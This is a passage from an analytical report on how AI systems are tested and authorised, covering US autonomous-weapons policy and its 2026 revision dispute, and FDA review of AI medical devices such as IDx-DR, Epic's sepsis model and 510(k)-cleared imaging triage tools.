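Congress can learn more than the public about how the directive is applied. Laws for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 require the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in the AGORA archive of AI laws, extends these requirements to waivers and legal reviews. The department must notify the committees of a waiver within 30 days and state the reason for it, the weapon concerned and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The annual report must now cover legal reviews,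 which gives elected politicians more access than in countries where the results stay inside the ministry.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

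Anthropic's limit ruled out a use altogether, whereas the directive allows that use if the weapon passes tests and reviews. If suppliers have to accept every lawful use, civilians depend more on the military's own tests and reviews.

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires testing and sets a demanding standard for robustness, which includes performance outside a system's intended conditions.

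Another clause, which appears to respond to the Anthropic dispute, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from cutting off soldiers' access during an operation, but it also means that a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act.

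The privacy group EPIC criticised the memorandum four days later in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Its claim that the memorandum removes guardrails seems premature for weapons testing, because the memorandum left the details to the new directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defence act on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the senior review into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House committee's version is shorter and leaves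 more to the Pentagon. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would survive.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June because he was concerned that a hurried update could shorten testing and lead to attacks on civilians or friendly forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident, so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Gallego asked what safeguards the new directive would contain and whether the office developing autonomous weapons had staff to work on civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when the news outlet NOTUS spoke to Gallego about a week after he sent the letter.

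NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement from a defence official that described the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may accurately describe current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop. A future commander could comply with the directive while using a weapon that selects and attacks targets without an operator's approval.

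The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the update, so this report has no new text to compare with the 2023 evidence rules. The department could have issued the update without announcing it, since the law requires it to notify Congress but not the public.

Meanwhile, the department has been building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations.

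### The cost of delay and the cost of less testing

Officials who want faster approval argue that an army without a useful weapon also loses lives, and that its enemies won't wait. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The remark was about defences against drones, not reviews under Directive 3000.09, but the administration argues similarly about military AI in general. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

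CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* notes that Russia is already using the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets by itself, and is learning from every engagement. The paper argues that the United States cannot learn as quickly by deliberating, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It proposes experimenting during training and exercises, with systematic evaluation, which is compatible with strict testing.

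Delay is clearly harmful, but little public evidence shows that the senior review causes much of it. No weapon had been required to go through the review by March 2019. It may have discouraged some proposals, since Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old directive did not explain how to start a review. The 2023 revision addressed that problem by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons developers. The department can already use the waiver in emergencies. Anyone arguing for weaker standing rules would have to show why these measures are not enough.

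The effect of shorter testing is easier to calculate. Suppose a range can stage 50 independent encounters a week between a loitering munition and civilian vehicles. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a mistaken attack, or 60 weeks of testing. If officials allow only 12 weeks, 600 such encounters support an error rate below 1 in 200. For every 10,000 civilian vehicles the munition encounters, the tests would then be consistent with up to about 50 mistaken attacks instead of 10. The munition might be no worse, but the army would have much weaker evidence for using it on a busy road.

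Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried about the rewrite and trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a munition that misses tanks or attacks their own side, but weaker reasons to reject one whose mistakes harm only civilians. Horowitz still wants Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

Other critics think even the 2023 rules are too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called them an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

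Some targeting decisions are made before a weapon is launched. US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran in 2026, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military site. Whatever part AI played, better tests of the missile would not have caught an error in the target data. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out attacks. This would extend the testing rules to more of the process, so critics of the memorandum could also support it.

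The Pentagon would need more testers to do all this. Its 2027 budget request for its autonomous warfare group is about $54 billion, up from $225 million when the group started in late 2025, but it has proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

Using a weapon in war can supply evidence that tests did not, but only if somebody records the failures. Britain gained no reliable failure rate from its use of the M85 in Iraq, because nobody recorded the duds systematically. The Senate's proposed repository would help prevent a similar gap in the records for autonomous weapons, if units report attacks on the wrong vehicle as well as malfunctions.

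## A retinal scanner cleared on a trial and a sepsis alert used without review

Hospitals keep better records than armies do. A patient's later notes often show that a program missed a disease or raised a false alarm, so outside researchers can count its errors. Researchers can compare two programs that reached American patients in 2018 in this way. IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*) looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, and the FDA authorised it based on a trial. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals used it without FDA review. Both makers claimed that their programs could discriminate in the diagnostic sense, which means telling patients who have a condition from those who don't.

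### De Novo classification and its special controls

A new device with no predicate (an earlier device to compare it with) falls by default into the FDA's highest-risk class. De Novo classification lets the maker argue that the risk is low or moderate. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that later makers can then use the first product as their predicate. IDx applied on 12 January 2018, and the FDA decided on 11 April. The University of Iowa (2018), whose research led to the product, reported that the FDA had designated it a "Breakthrough Device", which brings a faster review.

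The FDA attaches special controls to a new type of moderate-risk device. These are conditions that every later product of the same type must also meet. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the controls for retinal diagnostic software. Among other things, the maker must:

- test the software under the expected conditions of use, and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals;
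- justify any analysis that treats several samples from one patient as independent;
- measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
- provide training for operators and test whether it works;
- define in advance which software changes could affect safety or effectiveness;
- warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need follow-up care.

The rule on independence addresses a problem that also arises when a munition maker films one car a hundred times and counts the footage as a hundred trials. Article 36 reviewers have no such written rule. But the special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the FDA still has to judge whether a device is accurate enough.

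### How IDx tested the software

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which IDx paid for. Ten primary-care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The trial excluded people who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters.

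Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the camera. After four hours of training, they took two pictures of each eye and sent them to the software, which checked the image quality and then reported whether it had found more than mild retinopathy. During the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experts at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Another outside company held the locked software so that IDx could not alter it or see the results during the trial.

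Both the software and the reading centre produced a usable result for 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of those 198 (87.4%) and correctly passed 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from a statistical model, which adjusts specificity for a planned change during the trial, when the sites began looking for patients with high blood sugar in order to find enough cases.

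IDx had set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity after discussing them with the FDA. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. If the software had missed five more patients, the observed figure would also have been below 85%. The specificity result is stronger, since its whole interval lies above the 82.5% threshold.

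The software produced a result for 819 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre had graded (96.1%). (One passage in the FDA's summary puts the number graded at 857, which would make the rate 95.6%.) Ten of the 33 patients without a result had the disease. The FDA's warnings tell clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them. If clinics referred all 33, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease (88%) would get a referral.

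In the trial, 72.7% of positive results were correct (the positive predictive value), but about 24% of the patients had the disease. The rate was 19% among the 500 patients whom the sites had not recruited for high blood sugar. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 51%. A false alarm does little harm, because it sends the patient for an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

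In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a tougher reference standard, amateur photographers and a less selective group of patients. The M85 bomblet's performance dropped much more between the test range and Lebanon. The software's drop was also discovered before the product went on sale, because the FDA wanted evidence from the kind of clinic that would use it.

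### What the trial did not show

The trial compared the software with expert graders on a single day. It did not follow the patients afterwards, so it can't show that the software saved anyone's sight, led to earlier treatment or got patients to see a specialist. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. This is the main argument for screening in primary care, but it also suggests that some patients the software refers to a specialist will not go.

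The FDA accepted that the software would miss some cases of retinopathy and gave two reasons why the risk was tolerable. The disease advances slowly, so later screenings may still catch it, and some of the missed patients would see an eye doctor for their annual examination anyway. The second reason is weak, because people would need the product much less if they reliably went to those examinations.

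The first reason is better, because the software caught every patient in the more advanced grades, including all 16 with the most severe form. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a negative result comes with advice to screen again in 12 months. But in a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. If it missed the disease at the first screening, it would therefore probably miss it again unless the disease had got worse.

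A negative result could also reassure people about diseases that the software does not detect. The software gave negative results for six patients whose optic nerves had a feature associated with glaucoma, and for 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. The FDA requires a warning about this, but the trial did not test whether patients understand it.

The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity between racial groups, though with only 198 cases in total they could have missed a moderate one. Their table lists no analysable result for 34 of 265 black participants (13%) and 34 of 557 white participants (6%), a gap that chance would produce roughly once in a thousand trials. This casts doubt on their statement that the patients they could not analyse did not differ significantly by race from the rest. Some of the missing results were due to the reading centre and not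 the software, and cataracts or differences between sites may explain the gap. If the software fails to read some groups' eyes more often, measuring its sensitivity only on readable images won't reveal the problem.

In a later study in the Netherlands, the measured sensitivity of IDx-DR depended heavily on the reference standard. The 2025 review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that researchers compared the software with three retina specialists and found a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. (*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives a range of 79% to 91% for a Dutch study, which may be the same one.) Even at 68%, the negative predictive value was 97%, because few of the patients had the disease. Those figures imply that about 8% had it and that only about three in ten of the patients the software flagged needed referral.

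The software may still do better than ophthalmologists who examine the eye directly. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such doctors had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of standard. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is rough.

### What Epic claimed and what Michigan found

Epic Systems makes electronic health records, and its customers include more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model runs inside the record and calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a limit. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

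Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Researchers at Michigan Medicine checked this claim against the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model alerted staff to nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

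The Michigan researchers and Epic measured different things. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition close to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

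The timing matters especially because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, which then appears to predict the diagnosis. The model can therefore have a respectable AUC even if its score gives the doctor no new information.

Jercich reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was imprecise and had little clinical use. So Epic may have reported its AUC accurately, but a hospital that took the figure as a measure of how well the model gives early warning would still have been misled.

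### The figures for 1,000 admissions

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the Michigan hospital stays, according to HealthDay (2021). For 1,000 admissions, the study's figures work out roughly as follows:

- 70 patients develop sepsis;
- the model catches 23 of them and misses 47;
- it also raises false alarms for about 170 patients who do not have sepsis.

Staff would therefore have to assess about 190 patients to find 23 with sepsis. Among 190 patients picked at random, they would find about 13. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.8, while a positive result from IDx-DR multiplies the odds of retinopathy by about nine.

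A hospital could not have worked out any of this from Epic's AUC alone. If the special controls for retinal software had applied to the sepsis alert, Epic would also have had to provide its positive predictive value.

The Michigan result also came from one hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside studies of the model's first version have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model evidently performed as claimed in some places, but a hospital had to test it on its own patients to know whether it would do so there.

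### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addresses the main criticisms of the first. It uses a different statistical method, is trained on each hospital's own records, and defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition based on signs of infection and organ failure.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time, Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was close to what outsiders found. With the alert threshold set so that each version caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for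 the old one.

The next table converts these results into approximate numbers of patients for every 1,000 hospital visits, with the earlier Michigan study for comparison.

| Version and site | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 70 | 23 | 47 | 170 |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Second version, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
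| Second version, Emory (Georgia) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Second version, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because the newer study also counted people who only visited the emergency department. Even so, the Michigan hospital would have had about as many false alarms as before, although the new version caught a much larger share of cases.

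The table leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the second version caught there from 60% to 42%.

The live alerts may also have made the new version look more accurate than it was. Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infection partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which can then help the patient count as a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

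The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, and note that health systems often install such tools without this testing.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. This was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the release of the better model.

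### Why only one of the products went through review

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions, out of that definition. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, the exemption covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

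1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first criterion for the exemption because it analyses photographs of the retina. It would need authorisation even if it only advised an ophthalmologist who then looked at the same pictures. The sepsis model works mainly from information already in the patient's record and sends its warnings to clinicians, so its maker had a better argument for the exemption.

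Epic released the model in 2018, before the FDA published its final interpretation of these criteria in September 2022. That interpretation read the exemption narrowly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA then treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which fails the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions also failed it. A sepsis alert would have counted as a device for both reasons.

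Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had gone further than Congress intended, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, and others worried that developers would make their products less capable to avoid regulation, as the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. This concern is reasonable because, under the 2022 interpretation, a program that offered a doctor a list of five possible treatments could escape review, while one that recommended the single appropriate treatment could not.

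The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It still considers a single specific recommendation to be a device function, but it will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. It can withdraw this policy at any time. The FDA also deleted the statement about risk scores and moved the question of urgency to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation.

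The new policy would let a company sell, without authorisation, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, the company would need authorisation. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official explained that the 24-hour program needs authorisation because the decision is urgent, but that not every prediction about the next 24 hours would need it.

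Sepsis alerts did not benefit from the change. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. If a company tried to avoid this by showing a sepsis score without an alarm, the software would probably fail the fourth criterion, because clinicians would still have to act on the score within hours.

The FDA's view is therefore clear, but its guidance is not legally binding, and hundreds of hospitals went on using Epic's model after 2022. In April 2024, the FDA authorised a sepsis tool of this kind, Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, through the De Novo route. Clinicians use it on patients they already suspect of having an infection. Sepsis is more common among those patients than among all admissions, which makes a high positive predictive value easier to achieve.

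FDA review would have had drawbacks for Epic's model, because the second version is trained on each hospital's records and so differs slightly between customers. A single trial at a few sites could not show that every version works, and reviewing each one would be impractical. It would be sensible to require each hospital to test the model on its own past patients before switching on the alerts, as Wong and colleagues advise. This would cost much less than the IDx trial, since hospitals already have the records.

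Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such powers would not cover software that does not meet the definition of a device.

### Whether a clinician in the loop is a safeguard

The fourth criterion rests on the claim that software can do less harm if a professional can check its advice. This is plausible for some products. A doctor who sees a warning that two drugs interact can look up the interaction and usually has time to.

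The sepsis model is a much harder case, because staff can't find the patients it misses by checking its alerts. At Michigan, the first version raised no alert for about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, but to catch a missed case, someone has to suspect sepsis without being prompted. The FDA counts failing to act without a prompt as an error of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. If staff are reassured by the absence of an alert, they may notice fewer cases than they would without the model.

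False alarms cause a different problem, which is that nurses may stop responding to alerts. A positive predictive value of 12% means that staff must assess eight patients to find one with sepsis and will be right to dismiss most alerts. This differs from the risk with a weapon, where an operator who confirms targets may stop checking them because the system is usually right. The second version of the sepsis alert does not remove the risk that nurses will stop responding. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the workload but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

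Clinicians also need enough information to disagree with the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested a program, and which patient information was missing. It says that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use this information, but an official said at the March briefing that the agency had no specific recommendations for such a test. For IDx-DR, by contrast, the FDA required tests of the people who operate the camera. They had to obtain usable images from at least 80% of patients, and did so for 96%. The human role was therefore examined more closely for IDx-DR, which works without a doctor's judgement, than it has to be for software whose exemption depends on that judgement.

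The two systems also differ in who is responsible for errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. A maker that expects to pay for missed diagnoses has a strong reason to measure them. Without such a contract, a doctor who overrides a correct alert or follows a wrong one may be held responsible for the decision.

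Alerts can still help. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2022 in which a sepsis warning sent to both doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department led to faster antibiotic treatment. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the software, since a second person received the warning and could act on it. The 2026 study did not examine whether the new version of Epic's model reduces deaths. To find out whether clinicians make the model safer, researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without the alerts, and count the missed cases and unnecessary treatments in both.

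## AI imaging devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

IDx had to run a trial because there was no earlier product to compare its retinal scanner with. Most AI devices are cleared by comparison with an earlier device, through the FDA's 510(k) process. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of the 903 devices (97%) on the FDA's public list in August 2024 had been cleared this way. About three quarters were for radiology.

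The makers of many of these products claim that the product can distinguish patients who have a condition from those who don't. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, they support this claim by comparing the product with an earlier one.

### How 510(k) clearance works

The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, in four steps:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, which can be a competitor's product or its own earlier version.
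2. It shows that the two devices have the same intended use. Details such as the disease or the type of scan can differ if the FDA considers the general purpose to be the same.
3. It compares the technology. Any differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. If they do, the maker has to seek De Novo classification or premarket approval instead.
4. It submits performance data to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data can come from laboratory tests, past patients' scans or a clinical trial, but the law does not require a trial for every device.

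If the FDA agrees that a new device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate, it sends a letter permitting sale for the stated uses. In its standard wording, the FDA traces predicates back to devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when the present system became law, or to devices it has since reclassified.

Showing that a device is equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate, is reassuring only to the extent that there is good evidence for the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that some predicates had little clinical testing, and cites a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI. According to Windecker and colleagues, a company can also use a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled. That may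 be harmless if the recall was for a cracked handle, but not if it was for software that misread scans.

### From a blocked artery to a brain bleed

In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, a program from Viz.AI, through the De Novo route. ContaCT examines CT angiograms, which are scans of blood vessels taken after an injection of dye. If it detects a possible blockage in a large artery of the brain, it alerts a stroke specialist.

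Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of the FDA's record, reports that ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% on 300 past scans, half of them with a blockage. For 44 patients whose blockage it had caught, the alert came an average of 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes for the usual notification.

The FDA announced that later triage software for medical images could go through 510(k) if it had the same intended use. Another company, Aidoc, applied 27 days after the ContaCT decision and obtained clearance for its program BriefCase on 1 August. The category was so new that ContaCT was almost certainly the predicate. Unlike ContaCT, BriefCase looks for bleeding in the brain and uses CT scans taken without dye.

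In 2022 Aidoc obtained clearance for another version of BriefCase through a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for companies that change their own devices. The predicate, the device used for comparison, was therefore an earlier Aidoc product, not ContaCT.

| | ContaCT, February 2018 | BriefCase, August 2018 | BriefCase, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo | 510(k) | Special 510(k) |
| Looks for | A blocked large artery | Bleeding in the brain | Bleeding in the brain |
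| Type of scan | CT with dye | CT without dye | CT without dye |
| Test data | 300 past scans | Past scans from medical centres | 220 past scans from five US sites |
| Timing | Software's alert compared with the usual notification | Software's alert compared with the moment when a radiologist usually opened the scan | Time to the software's alert |

Aidoc tested its BriefCase software on its own scans instead of relying on ContaCT's accuracy figures, so this chain of comparisons is better than critics of 510(k) might expect. But BriefCase did inherit ContaCT's broader claim that an alert gets urgent patients seen sooner.

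The timing evidence for that claim changed from one device to the next. Viz.AI compared one notification with another. Innolitics' *K180647* records that Aidoc compared the software's alert with the moment when a radiologist opened the scan. But a radiologist who receives an alert still has to open the scan. If that takes 20 minutes, the time saved is 20 minutes less than Aidoc's comparison suggests. Neither comparison measured whether patients recovered better.

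The next company can copy the claim almost exactly. The FDA cleared Rapid ICH, another program for finding brain bleeds, in March 2020. Its intended use matches BriefCase's nearly word for word in the copies that Innolitics publishes. Copying the wording is sensible because applicants have to show that their device has the same intended use as the predicate.

Lin and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk could accumulate over generations of devices. Suppose the first product catches 88% of cases and each of five successors catches two percentage points fewer than its predicate. The last one would catch 78%. A test on 150 scans with the disease has a margin of error of about five points, so no single comparison would reliably reveal the decline, but a fixed minimum sensitivity would rule it out. There is no evidence that such a decline has happened with triage software, and newer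 models may well be better.

### The evidence for a typical triage tool

An application for a triage tool usually contains a statement of intended use, a side-by-side comparison with the earlier device (the predicate), records of software testing and a study on past scans. The study measures the software alone, without a radiologist responding to it.

Innolitics' *K221240* lists sensitivity, specificity and time to notification for the 2022 version of BriefCase, measured on 220 cases. If half of those scans showed a bleed and the software detected 90% of the bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 83% to 94%, which is reasonably precise for the group as a whole. But each of the five sites would have supplied only about 22 scans with a bleed on average, too few to show whether the software worked equally well at all of them.

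Test sets like ContaCT's also contain a far higher proportion of scans showing disease than is usual in a hospital. With a blockage in half of the test scans, about 89% of ContaCT's alerts were correct. If 1,000 hospital patients were scanned and 50 had a blockage, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 44 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 31% of alerts would be correct.

The makers' main safeguard is limiting what the software does. ContaCT does not remove scans from the radiologist's queue, and BriefCase shows only a small preview marked "not for diagnostic use". A radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the patient should wait about as long as they would have without it.

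This is a good reason to demand less evidence than for IDx-DR, which gives its result without a doctor. However, it holds only if radiologists read unflagged scans as promptly and carefully as before. In the example above, the six patients whose blockages the software missed could wait behind some of the 99 false alarms. A study on past scans can't measure that delay, or whether radiologists read less carefully when they see no alert.

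### Updating a model without a new submission

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with retraining, this could mean a new application every few months. A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes which modifications the company will make and how it will assess them.

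Suppose a hospital supplier is about to introduce a new CT scanner, and the maker of a triage tool wants to retrain its model on images from that scanner. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The maker describes the planned retraining in its original application, along with the data, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve.
2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
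3. When images from the new scanner become available, the maker retrains the model and runs the agreed tests.
4. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new submission. If it fails, or if the change goes beyond the plan, the maker can't use the plan to release it.

The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The agency's public database shows whether it has authorised such a plan for a particular device.

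A plan settles in advance which changes need another review. Article 36 reviewers often have to decide this after the software has changed. But a plan protects patients only if its tests are demanding. If each version only has to come close to the previous one, accuracy can decline gradually, as it can along a chain of predicates. The maker should compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed, and include some new scans in each test.

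### What the public summaries leave out

Three research teams have used the FDA's list to check how much evidence is public. Their samples overlap heavily, so their findings do not independently confirm one another.

Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 660 (95.5%) gave no demographic information about the people studied. Only 60 summaries reported results separately for groups such as men and women, the minimum needed to check for group bias, and only one did so for skin tone. Sensitivity appeared in 24% of the summaries and positive predictive value in 6%, although the FDA requires both for retinal software like IDx-DR.

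The same study gives the share of devices reporting randomised trials as 1.6%, which is six of the 368 summaries that named a study design. Those six are 0.9% of all 691 devices.

Lin and colleagues found that the share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, while the share that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

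Windecker and colleagues checked whether a clinical performance study had been done by the maker of each of the 903 devices they reviewed. According to the public record, 505 devices (56%) had one and 218 (24%) did not. The record had no information on this for the other 180 (20%). About half of the records for the 505 devices did not include the study's design. Among those that did, 193 studies used past data, 41 followed new patients without randomising them and 12 were randomised. The researchers also found some devices with a high AUC but a very low sensitivity or specificity.

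In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials linked from the FDA's summary pages for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. They found such trials for 34 devices. The main measure was accuracy or another indirect marker for 28 of these and workflow for three. For the other three, it was something patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

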